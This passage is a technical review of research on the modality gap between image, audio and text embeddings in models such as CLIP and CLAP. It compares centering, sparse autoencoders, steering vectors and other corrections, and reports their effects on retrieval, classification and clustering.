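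Classifiers need more care, because a probe that works on photographs can fail on captions. The probe (0, 1) with no constant and the probe (1, 1) with a constant of −2 both classify the photographs correctly. On the captions, the first probe is still correct, but the second labels both as cats. You can't tell from the photographs alone which probe will transfer, because they all have the same first coordinate. Centering each modality before fitting the probe avoids the problem.

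In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) used text to find faults in image classifiers. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that Zhang's group treated the gap as a constant. Of the earlier methods they review for removing the gap, this was the only one that didn't make comparisons between images and text less accurate.

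### When the gap is more than an offset

The cancellation isn't enough if images and text represent the same content with different geometry. Let c list how much of each concept a scene contains. Suppose the image embedding is m_I + Ac and the text embedding is m_T + Bc, where m_I and m_T are the means and A and B are matrices. A concept direction d then becomes Ad among images and Bd among texts.

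For example, suppose d is (1, 1), images triple its first coordinate, and texts triple its second. The directions become (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6. Centering can't bring them closer, because the means have already canceled. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the image variances are 9 and 1 and the text variances are 1 and 9. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the modality then makes the two directions match. In general, whitening each modality still leaves an unknown rotation between them, and finding it requires matched pairs.

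Images and captions can also differ in which concepts occur together. If most dog photographs show the outdoors but captions rarely mention it, the image direction for "dog" includes the outdoors, unlike the text direction.

Some content, such as the cropping of a photograph, appears in only one modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues write an image embedding as ω + γ, where ω is specific to images and γ is content that text can share. Its dot product with caption yᵢ is ω·yᵢ + γ·yᵢ. If ω·yᵢ is the same for every caption, removing ω leaves the ranking unchanged. Two captions swap places only if the difference between their ω·yᵢ terms is larger than the difference between their γ·yᵢ terms and has the opposite sign. For example, if the shared terms are 0.30 and 0.25 and the image-specific terms are 0 and 0.10, the second caption ranks higher with ω (0.35 to 0.30), and the first ranks higher without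 it.

They argue that such swaps should be rare between images and captions, because image-specific directions are nearly perpendicular to text-specific ones, so ω·yᵢ is close to 0. This argument doesn't apply to comparisons between two images, which share the same image-specific directions. Even between images and captions, rescaling the caption embeddings to unit length can change the ranking, because removing their text-specific parts shortens some more than others.

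### Writing an image as a sum of words

A direct test of whether text directions apply to images is to describe an image embedding entirely with word embeddings. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images and text from the web. For each image, their method finds weights w that minimize

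‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at least 0

Here z is the image embedding, the columns of C are the word embeddings, and λ sets the penalty on the sum of the weights, which keeps most of them at 0. In the experiments, 5 to 20 words typically had nonzero weights.

The gap makes this impossible without centering. In the invented example, any sum of captions with positive weights has a negative first coordinate, so it can't come close to a photograph. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of MS COCO photographs from each image and the mean of the vocabulary from each word, then rescale both to unit length. Before this step, the average cosine was about 0.3 between two random images or two random captions, and near 0 between a random image and a random caption. Afterwards, all three averages were about 0. Centering brings these averages near 0 whatever the embeddings mean, so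 they don't show that matching images and words now coincide.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, gives better evidence. Without centering, the method did worse at classifying images, reconstructing their embeddings and finding relevant concepts. Bhalla and colleagues measured relevance by comparing the chosen concepts with the words in human captions of the same images. Centering therefore improved the method's choice of concepts. The size of that benefit may depend on the ban on negative weights, since a method that could subtract words would have another way to compensate for the gap. The choice of mean could also matter, since subtracting the MS COCO mean from a different kind of image, such as chest X-rays, would leave an offset that the method would then fit with words.

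The approach also assumes that concepts combine by addition. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one. The embedding of the combined image was roughly the average of the two originals' embeddings, with a cosine of about 0.76 to their best weighted sum. Some of this similarity comes from the shared offset. If every pair of images had a cosine of 0.3, the best weighted sum of two images would have a cosine of 0.37 with an unrelated third, well below the observed value.

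The resulting sums of words classified images almost as well as the original embeddings but reconstructed those embeddings poorly, often no better than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also encodes non-semantic details of an image. Poor reconstruction need not reduce classification accuracy, because the test compares images only with text. A sum of words can therefore omit any part of an image embedding that is perpendicular to all text embeddings without affecting the result.

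The researchers could check some of the descriptions against the images. The method associated ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs contained purple flowers. Deleting concepts had selective effects. When the researchers set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to 0 in photographs of celebrities, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

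### Sparse autoencoders trained on both modalities

A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts from the embeddings instead of taking them from a list of words. Researchers can train one on images and text together and check which features are active for each modality. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, did this for CLIP and three other models with 600,000 embeddings from MS COCO. They gave each feature a modality score:

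modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

A feature scores 1 if it is active only for images and 0 if it is active only for text. In all four models, almost every feature was active for only one modality, yet many features had directions nearly perpendicular to the subspace that encodes modality.

These two findings are compatible because an autoencoder uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it. In the invented example, a feature could write the dog direction, (0, 1), but detect dogs with the score x·(1, 1) − 2.5, which is positive for the dog photograph and negative for the other three items. The offset determines when the feature is active, even though the direction it writes is unrelated to modality. A feature that is active only for images may therefore represent a concept that text embeddings also contain.

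To match image features with text features for the same concept, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for each pair of features. The score is the cosine between the two features' directions multiplied by how strongly they are active together on matching images and captions. A "dog" feature for photographs and a separate one for captions would have a high score.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the number of image and text features depended strongly on the mix of images and text in the training data, so these counts aren't a stable property of the model. The features also varied with the random starting weights. Across five runs on the same embeddings, matched features had an average similarity of only 0.16, though the average was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which accounted for 99% of all activation.

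Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that standard autoencoders split concepts that the model shares across images and text. They assume that a shared concept should have the same energy, or average squared activation, in both. During training, they add a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar activations. They then compute a modality score from each feature's energies and call the feature shared if its score is between 0.05 and 0.95.

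The two papers' scores are not interchangeable. If a feature is active equally often in both modalities but four times as strongly for images, it scores 0.80 by average activation and 0.94 by energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues would still count it as shared. They report that the exact threshold matters little, because most of their scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

They first tested the reward on synthetic data with known concepts. When the two modalities shared concepts, the similarity between learned and true activation patterns was 0.52 with the reward and 0.29 without it. When the concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the similarity was 0.81 with the reward and 0.83 without it. The reward improved recovery without producing false shared concepts, although 0.52 is far from complete recovery.

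For real models, they measured which features link images to captions. They divided the total bridge score of pairs with at least one shared feature by that of pairs with none, so a ratio above 1 means that pairs with a shared feature account for more than half of the total score. The table gives this ratio for CLIP. The matching pursuit design picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains of the embedding. BatchTopK, which Papadimitriou and colleagues used, keeps the strongest activations in each batch.

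| Autoencoder | 20 active features, smaller dictionary | 50 active features, larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the reward | 4.23 | 2.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |

The reward raised this ratio by more than a factor of ten in CLIP but only by a factor of 1.6 to 4 in the other five models, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the tenfold increase as holding across models. Some increase is expected because the reward directly favors similar activations for matching pairs. With the larger dictionary, BatchTopK reached the same ratio without any reward. Whether a concept in CLIP looks shared therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder, so the finding that almost all features belong to one modality shouldn't count as a fact about CLIP alone.

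### Removing features compared with subtracting means

A few modality-specific features were much stronger than the rest. The strongest text-only features had an average cosine of 0.96 with one another. No two were ever active on the same text, but together they covered almost every text. In effect, the autoencoder had stored the mean text embedding as several near-copies of one feature. Other modality-specific features represented narrower content, such as badly cropped images or lists of names.

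If those strong features account for the whole gap, deleting all modality-specific features should have the same effect as subtracting each modality's mean. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the two on six models, and the table shows the averages. Recall is the share of images and captions whose nearest neighbor in a batch of 256 pairs is the correct match. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the points of one group would have to move to turn it into the other, so a lower value means more overlap.

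| Measure | No correction | Means subtracted | Modality-specific features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, LAION | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Recall, MS COCO | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Classification accuracy, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Wasserstein distance, LAION | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Wasserstein distance, MS COCO | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Wasserstein distance, ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

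Subtracting means was better for matching images with captions, while removing features made the two groups overlap more. According to the paper's summary, removing the features closes the gap without harming performance. That holds for the larger version of OpenCLIP on LAION, where recall stayed at 0.96, but recall fell from 0.88 to 0.76 in the smaller CLIP model.

The comparison puts subtraction at a disadvantage on overlap because the subtracted means came from LAION, even in the tests on MS COCO and ImageNet. On MS COCO, the two groups' means were still 0.43 apart after subtraction. Subtracting means computed on MS COCO would have removed that difference.

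All of these numbers were measured on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which had already lost a good deal of information. Reconstruction alone lowered CLIP's recall on MS COCO from 0.71 to 0.53, far more than either correction changed it. The results show that a mean offset doesn't account for the whole difference between the two distributions, but the rest doesn't seem to obstruct matching, since removing it didn't help.

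Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested whether text can edit an image embedding. They used a collection of fashion photographs in which each example has a source image, a target image and a description of the difference, such as "is not red but blue". When they added the whole description to the source image, a classifier based on distance to nearby images could distinguish the resulting vectors from real images with 86% to 99% accuracy, where 50% is chance. When they added only the shared features of the description, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%, but retrieval of the target improved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

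The description is a single text embedding rather than a difference between two, so it includes the text offset. Subtracting the text mean first, or using the difference between the embeddings of "blue" and "red", would cancel the offset without an autoencoder. Comparing those methods with the shared features would show how much the autoencoder adds.

### Audio and text

Sound recordings provide a clearer case in which correcting the mean isn't enough. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, studied CLAP, a family of models that embed audio and text together in the way CLIP embeds images and text. They centered each modality and looked for pairs of directions, u for text and v for audio, along which matching embeddings vary together most strongly. If the rows of T and A are the centered text and audio embeddings, the pairs come from the singular value decomposition

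TᵀA = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are the paired directions, and Σ contains their covariances up to a constant factor. The decomposition also tests whether audio and text differ only by a constant offset and unrelated noise. If they did, TᵀA would be close to the covariance matrix of the shared content, and each u would equal its v in the directions along which that content varies.

In a CLAP model with 1,024 dimensions, only about the first 100 pairs of directions varied together noticeably. The cosine between u and v also dropped sharply within those 100. A low cosine in later pairs is not very informative, because directions with almost no shared variation are largely arbitrary. The leading pairs corresponded roughly to kinds of sound, such as speech and machinery, although the first pair combined traffic with birdsong. The remaining 924 dimensions accounted for roughly 15% of the squared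 length of the centered embeddings but contributed almost nothing to the similarity between matching audio and text.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether audio could replace text as an input. They trained a model to write captions from text embeddings, then gave it audio embeddings. The CIDEr scores below measure how closely its captions match human captions in two collections of recordings.

| Method | Clotho | AudioCaps |
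|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted | 30.8 | 46.8 |
| Audio replaced by an average of similar texts | 42.3 | 65.1 |
| First 100 paired coordinates only | 41.8 | 64.1 |
| Trained and tested on audio | 41.1 | 63.0 |

Keeping 100 coordinates worked as well as training on audio directly, while shifting the mean did much worse. The other 924 coordinates contained little that the captioning model could use. Even a model trained and tested on those coordinates of text embeddings scored only 12.0 on Clotho, compared with 5.4 for a model with no input.

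The 100-coordinate method removes the means, drops the weakly shared directions and replaces each audio direction with its text counterpart. The last change amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so the improvement over mean shifting could come from the rotation, from dropping directions or from both. The method also needs matching pairs to find its directions, whereas the two means can be computed from unpaired recordings and texts.

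### Steering images with text and text with images

A model may use similar directions in different ways. Zeng and colleagues tested this by steering three models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid) that each use a single set of weights to generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they computed one mean difference from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a teacher is sad" and "a teacher is happy", and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They then added each vector to the activations during both text and image generation.

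Another AI model judged whether each steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one. Zeng and colleagues averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths, then divided the transferred vector's average by that of the native vector, which comes from the same modality as the output. In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors had on average 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text.

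| Concept in UniAR | Cosine between text and image vectors | Text vector's share of native effect on images | Image vector's share of native effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Happy or sad | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Old or young | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Dirty or clean | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Near or far | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
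| Large or small | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Right or left | −0.02 | 0.07 | – |

The text average leaves out the left/right concept because even the native vector barely worked for it in text, but the image average includes it. Without that concept, the image average would rise to 95%, so transfer from text to images was considerably stronger than transfer from images to text.

These shares compare vectors at different strengths. Zeng and colleagues ended each range of strengths just past the point where outputs broke down. For images, the range for text vectors was 1.5 times as wide as the range for native vectors in UniAR, and about three times as wide in Emu3.5 and Liquid. At middle layers in Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors affected images more on average than native vectors did, mainly because the native vectors were weak. Image vectors had 59% of the native effect on text in Emu3.5 and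 39% in Liquid. Vectors may transfer better in UniAR because its image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, while the other two models use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels.

The transfer occurred despite a clear gap. The next table gives average cosines between random activations at the middle layers. For the centered values, Zeng and colleagues scaled every activation to unit length and subtracted the midpoint between the image mean and the text mean.

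| Activations compared | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from text, raw | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Two from text, centered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Two from images, raw | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two from images, centered | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| One from each, raw | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| One from each, centered | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

In UniAR, images and text look similar by raw cosine because they share a large offset. Subtracting a common midpoint removes that offset but leaves the gap, with images on one side and text on the other. If the two means then lie at g and −g, the average cosine is positive within a modality and negative by about the same amount across modalities, as in the table. These values imply that the gap accounts for about 17% of the squared length of UniAR's centered activations. Subtracting each modality's own mean would bring all three average cosines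 close to 0.

Cosine similarity between the text and image vectors didn't reliably predict transfer. For near and far, the cosine in UniAR was 0.03, yet each transferred vector had at least 85% of the native effect. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosine, since vectors from two random halves of the same pairs had a cosine of at least 0.91 in UniAR. The text and image vectors point in different directions even when both change the same concept.

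Zeng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and the transferred vector's share of the native effect, pooled over the three models and both directions of transfer. The separate results vary widely:

| Model and transfer | Correlation with share of native effect | Correlation with the transferred vector's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
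| Emu3.5, text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Three correlations in the middle column are positive and statistically significant. In the last column, only UniAR's text-to-image correlation remains positive and significant. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the link between cosine and transfer depends on dividing by the native effect. Each correlation uses only seven concepts at three depths, and results for the same concept at different depths are unlikely to be independent.

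Transfer sometimes worked even for concepts that seem to belong to one modality. A text vector for formal language gave people in UniAR's images more formal clothes. An image vector for low resolution made one description vague and shortened it from 65 words to 36, while other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words. Zeng and colleagues selected these examples by hand, and other concepts transferred less well. A vector for camera height moved the viewpoint in images up or down, but in text it only made "below" somewhat more likely to follow "The shot was taken from", and "below" never became the most likely next word.

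## Does closing the modality gap improve performance?

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings helps some tasks and hurts others, and the effect depends as much on the method as on the task. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, compared four methods on three tasks, using versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, a later model of the same kind. They first computed the leading principal component of the pooled image and text embeddings. For every model and dataset, it accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. The offset between the two groups therefore lies almost entirely along one direction, called v below.

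### Four operations on the gap

In the table, z is an embedding, μ is the mean embedding of its modality, and b is the average of z·v over that modality. The last three columns give changes from the original embeddings.

| Operation | New embedding | Classification accuracy | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fixed offset | z − bv | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
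| Projecting out the gap direction | z − (z·v)v | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projecting and rescaling | the same, scaled to unit length | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centering each modality in full | z − μ, scaled to unit length | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Classification matches an image to one of a list of class names. Ordinary retrieval ranks captions for an image or images for a caption. Its score is mean recall, the average share of queries whose correct match appears in the top 1, 5 or 10 results. Mixed retrieval ranks images and texts together in one index. Its score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

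Sharma and Saxena explain the differences by splitting the score. Let x be an image embedding and t a text embedding, with components x⊥ and t⊥ perpendicular to v. Along v, write the image's coordinate as b_I + r_x and the text's as b_T + r_t, where b_I and b_T are the averages for each modality. Then

x·t = x⊥·t⊥ + b_I b_T + b_I r_t + b_T r_x + r_x r_t

When many texts are ranked against one image, b_I b_T and b_T r_x are the same for every text, so they can't change the ranking. The term b_I r_t can change it, because texts differ in how far they lie along the gap.

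### A class bias in classification

Subtracting the fixed offset from an image changes its score with class name t by −b_I(t·v). Suppose b_I is 0.4 and two class names have coordinates of −0.30 and −0.35 along v. Their scores rise by 0.12 and 0.14, so the second class gains 0.02 on the first for every image. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that multiplies the odds of the second class over the first by more than seven. Subtracting an offset from the class names instead would change all of an image's scores equally, so it would not change the predictions.

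The fixed offset changed 27% of predictions but lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Predictions for 7.8% of images went from right to wrong, and 5.8% went from wrong to right. The remaining changes were from one wrong class to another.

### A scale error in ordinary retrieval

Projecting out v shortens each embedding by a different amount, and rescaling then erases those differences in length. Suppose an image has a coordinate of 0.4 along v, and two captions have −0.3 and −0.6. After projection the captions have lengths of 0.95 and 0.80. If the cosines between their perpendicular parts and the image's are 0.30 and 0.32, the scores are as follows:

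| Score | Caption at −0.3 | Caption at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| After projection | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| After projection and rescaling | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking because it raises the shorter caption's score more. Class names have the same problem, which explains why rescaling increased the drop in classification performance from 2.13 to 9.14 points.

Sharma and Saxena tried to repair the ranking by multiplying each candidate's rescaled score by N^γ, where N is its length after projection. With γ = 0 nothing changes, and γ = 1 restores the ranking from plain projection. For captions, they estimate the exponent as

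γ = 1 + |b_I| / (|b_T| s)

where s is the average cosine between matched pairs after projection and rescaling. The exponent is above 1 because a short caption is also one that lies far along the gap, on the opposite side from the image, and the original score penalized it for that. The correction has to restore this penalty as well as the lost length.

Projection and rescaling lowered mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707. The correction raised it to 0.844, recovering 95.4% of the loss. But a candidate's length after projection is √(1 − (z·v)²), so the correction mostly restores information that the projection removed. It also never beat the original embeddings on average, so it helps explain the loss but has little practical use.

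The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the best-fitting exponents across 16 configurations. But using the same exponent for every configuration reached a recall of 0.841, so choosing one for each added very little. Predictions also transferred poorly to an OpenCLIP ConvNeXt, which has a different design. Sharma and Saxena fixed their predictions for all three tasks before testing that model. They correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven measured quantities fell within its predicted range, and they ordered the four operations correctly for only one task.

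### Sorting by modality in a mixed index

In a mixed index, the term b_I b_T is no longer the same for every candidate. Candidates from the query's own modality get an advantage, as in the simple model of CLIP's gap. This advantage is 0.34 for a gap of 0.82.

That was enough to make the search fail in the main mixed test, where the only relevant result was the query's partner in the other modality. The original embeddings scored 0.0002. Projecting out v raised the score to 0.216, and full centering raised it to 0.242. Removing the second principal component or a random direction hardly helped. These gains are real, but any large gap guarantees failure on this test. After either correction, the results were still heavily sorted by modality.

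*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed centering for this purpose, in a method called GR-CLIP. It focused on collections where some documents contain both an image and text. The gap causes an additional problem there because the embeddings of these documents lie between the two groups. Sharma and Saxena tested full centering on one such collection, MixBench, using text queries. The score rose from 0.454 to 0.689, compared with 0.661 for projecting out v. This is better evidence for centering than the artificial index, since the original embeddings already worked moderately well.

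### Shifting can concentrate predictions on a few classes

Another common way to close the gap is to move the image and text embeddings toward each other. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) subtracted αg from every image embedding and added αg to every class-name embedding, where g is the image mean minus the text mean, then rescaled the results. They tested CLIP on ten classification datasets. Small shifts often improved accuracy slightly, but α = 0.5 reduced it by an average of 15.1 points. They call this setting over-correction, although it makes the two means exactly equal before rescaling.

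The errors were concentrated in a few classes. At each dataset's worst setting, the five most common incorrect classes received an average of 67% of the images that CLIP had previously classified correctly, though this figure is inflated because two of the datasets have only ten classes. For every image, the shift adds −α(g·t) to the score of class name t. This quantity predicted which classes would receive too many images, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.89. Subtracting it from the scores made predictions less concentrated and, in most datasets, recovered part of the lost accuracy. A larger CLIP model also lost 10.5 points of accuracy on average, and 22 points on ImageNet.

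Shifting and centering both bring the image and text means together, but they affect class scores differently. If μ_I and μ_T are the image and text means, class name t has an average score of μ_I·t over all images. Before rescaling, centering subtracts this amount, so every class has the same average score. Shifting to the midpoint changes the average to ½(μ_I + μ_T)·t, apart from a constant. The images and class names then share a nonzero mean, and class names close to it score well with almost every image.

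The experimental results are consistent with this. When Sato and colleagues centered the embeddings after shifting them, accuracy varied by 0.2 points on average over the range of α, compared with 18.5 points without centering.

Centering still doesn't reliably improve classification. Compared with the original embeddings, it changed accuracy by anywhere from −4.2 points on photographs of flowers to +4.1 points on satellite images. The gain on satellite images reached 15.3 points with a generic prompt that didn't mention satellites. Centering removes any advantage a class has regardless of the image, which makes sense if the classes are about equally common, but the flower dataset is among the most unbalanced of the ten. Sharma and Saxena found an average gain of 2.47 points, but they used only five datasets, including the satellite images, so the gain may not hold for a different selection.

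### What centering leaves behind

In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that centering lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points. The data used to compute the means may explain part of the disagreement. Sharma and Saxena used half of each test dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues state that their baselines all used the same training data, a collection of web images and captions.

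Centering also hurt image-to-text retrieval much more than text-to-image retrieval. On MS COCO, the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct fell from 53.4% to 43.7%, while the share of captions whose top-ranked image was correct fell only from 35.4% to 34.4%. The average loss of 0.014 in the earlier comparison combines both directions and three cutoffs, so it can hide a large loss in one direction at one cutoff.

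Liu and colleagues separate the distance between the means from what they call the distribution gap, which is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched pairs after centering. They report that centering cut the distance between the means by 97% and left the distribution gap at 0.685. Centering can't change the distribution gap, because they define it on centered embeddings. But its value shows that an image and its caption have an average cosine of only about 0.32 even after centering.

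They fine-tuned CLIP to reduce both quantities, using a loss that also compares images with images and texts with texts. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight of these comparisons. For joint clustering, they grouped images and class prompts together and measured agreement with the true classes by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For captioning, they trained a text generator on text embeddings and then gave it image embeddings.

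| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | Correct top caption | Joint clustering (ARI) | Captioning (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 53.4% | 0.318 | 0.210 |
| Centered | 60.2% | 43.7% | 0.306 | 0.227 |
| Fine-tuned, weight 0.05 | 57.8% | 48.6% | 0.385 | 0.254 |
| Fine-tuned, weight 0.5 | 54.9% | 45.5% | 0.516 | 0.330 |

Stronger alignment made image embeddings better substitutes for text embeddings but less useful for classification. Across the fine-tuned versions, the distribution gap explained 98.6% of the variance in captioning scores. This relationship doesn't extend to other methods. CS-Aligner, a competing method, had a smaller distribution gap than the original model (0.617) but a lower captioning score (0.174).

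### Clustering and medical classification

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the gap matters little for finding individual matches but a lot for grouping. If images sit at +δ and texts at −δ around a shared class center, every squared distance to that center grows by ‖δ‖². A clustering algorithm may then separate images from texts before it separates cats from dogs, although the same shift can leave the ranking of captions for one image unchanged.

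Shifting the embeddings of a trained video, audio and text model to close the gap improved clustering by 17.5 points on V-measure, a score from 0 to 100 for agreement with known categories, but barely changed retrieval. Centering did not improve clustering in the joint clustering test of Liu and colleagues, so the gain from removing an offset depends heavily on the data and the number of clusters.

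They also trained models with a loss that pulls matched pairs together and spreads the centers of the pairs apart. These are the results on MS COCO:

| Training | Gap | Clustering (V-measure) | Retrieval (top result correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.47 | 13.0 | 74.6% |
| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 13.0 | 73.2% |
| New loss | 0.03 | 23.6 | 70.3% |

Using a fixed temperature removed three quarters of the gap without improving V-measure. At least part of the improvement under the new loss must therefore come from something other than the smaller gap, probably the closer matching of individual pairs. Retrieval also fell by 4.3 points, so describing it as unaffected seems inaccurate.

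Restrepo and colleagues tested medical tasks in which image and text complement each other, such as diagnosing an eye disease from a retinal photograph and a patient's details. They shifted both sets of embeddings toward their midpoint by an adjustable amount, rescaled them, joined each image's vector to its text's vector, and trained a linear probe on the result. Partly closing the gap generally improved the probe. Closing it completely sometimes gave slightly worse results than closing it partly, mainly for medical models on the two retinal datasets.

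They suggest that full closure removes information specific to each modality. Closure can't do this directly, because moving a unit sphere by less than its radius and rescaling still leaves different embeddings at different positions. The probe also receives the image and text in separate halves of its input, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Without the rescaling, a probe with a constant term could undo the shift completely.

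A likelier explanation is that closing the gap changes how quickly the probes learn by gradient descent. Medical embeddings form very narrow cones, so the differences between patients are small compared with the shared offset. Moving the embeddings to the midpoint shortens that offset, and rescaling then enlarges the differences. Restrepo and colleagues used a low learning rate and stopped training early, so learning speed could have affected their results. Training the probes to convergence, or centering and standardizing their inputs, would test this.

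### Are CLIP's image-to-image similarities misaligned?

CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, yet many people use cosines between its image embeddings to find similar images. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that these cosines are misaligned because training doesn't calibrate them. They avoid comparing images directly by turning the query image into a text embedding. An optimizer adjusts an artificial word until the embedding of "a photo of" followed by that word matches the image's embedding. This inversion improves image retrieval but takes 150 optimization steps per query, and the reverse procedure, for comparing texts, takes 1,000.

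Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the theory and the evidence. The theory, from earlier work, is that two images can have the same cosine with a caption whether they are close together or far apart. Herzog and Wang reply that this holds for one caption but not for many, because in d dimensions an image's dot products with d linearly independent caption embeddings determine its own embedding. If the rows of T are those caption embeddings and s lists the dot products, the image's embedding is x = T⁻¹s. The image embeddings then determine all the image-to-image cosines.

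This refutes the claim that the cosines are arbitrary, but they could still be inaccurate. Training never fixes the image–text cosines exactly, and when captions hardly vary along some direction, small errors in these cosines produce larger errors in the image's coordinate along that direction. For example, with the captions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), an error of 0.01 in the second dot product changes the image's second coordinate by 0.1.

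Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive. Supporters of the misalignment theory had pointed out that many pairs of images from different classes have higher cosines than pairs from the same class. Herzog and Wang found almost the same overlap in SigLIP and in SigLIP2, which also trains on comparisons between images. On a simple test with cats and dogs, CLIP scored 87.1 with image queries and 99.3 with text queries. But DINOv2, trained only on images, scored 81.8 with image queries. Unlike the word "dog", a photograph of a dog on a sofa doesn't specify whether the user wants dogs or sofas.

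Inversion may therefore work because it reduces an image to its main subject. To test this, Herzog and Wang embedded the prompt "a photo of x" for each ImageNet class name, found the principal components of these embeddings and projected image embeddings onto the first half of the components. The table gives mean average precision, averaged over 13 datasets. A score of 100 means that all images of the right class rank first.

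| Model | Trains on image pairs | Original | Inversion | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | no | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | no | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | yes | 58.6 | – | 64.4 |

The projection beat inversion in 51 of 52 comparisons while keeping image embeddings in the image modality. It helped SigLIP2 as much as SigLIP, so a missing image-to-image loss can't be the main reason it helps. However, it lowered precision by 2.3 points in finding driving scenes with the same weather, a task where the background matters more than the main object.

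Classification from labeled images fits the same account. With 16 examples per class, the projection raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 77.5% when the classifier used cosine similarity to each class's average image embedding. With a linear discriminant, which uses the covariance to weight directions, accuracy was 79.5% without the projection and 79.6% with it. The information was already in the embeddings, but plain cosine similarity weighted it badly for this task. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out misalignment. They also support the original practical complaint by showing that the raw cosine is a poor choice for retrieving objects.

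*IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami et al., 2026) accepts the misalignment theory but offers a much faster remedy. Every image–text score in CLIP depends on the product W_IᵀW_T of the encoders' final linear maps, W_I for images and W_T for text. The singular value decomposition of this product gives pairs of image and text directions, ordered by how strongly the product stretches them. A few pairs at the top have very large singular values, a few at the bottom have very small ones, and the rest have fairly similar values. IsoCLIP removes the top and bottom directions from W_I and compares images using the rest.

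On CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised average precision on 13 datasets from 46.3 to 52.8, compared with 49.4 for inversion. A query took about 6 milliseconds instead of almost two seconds. Flattening all the singular values of W_I, which resembles whitening, reached only 49.0, so choosing which directions to keep mattered more than making them equally strong.

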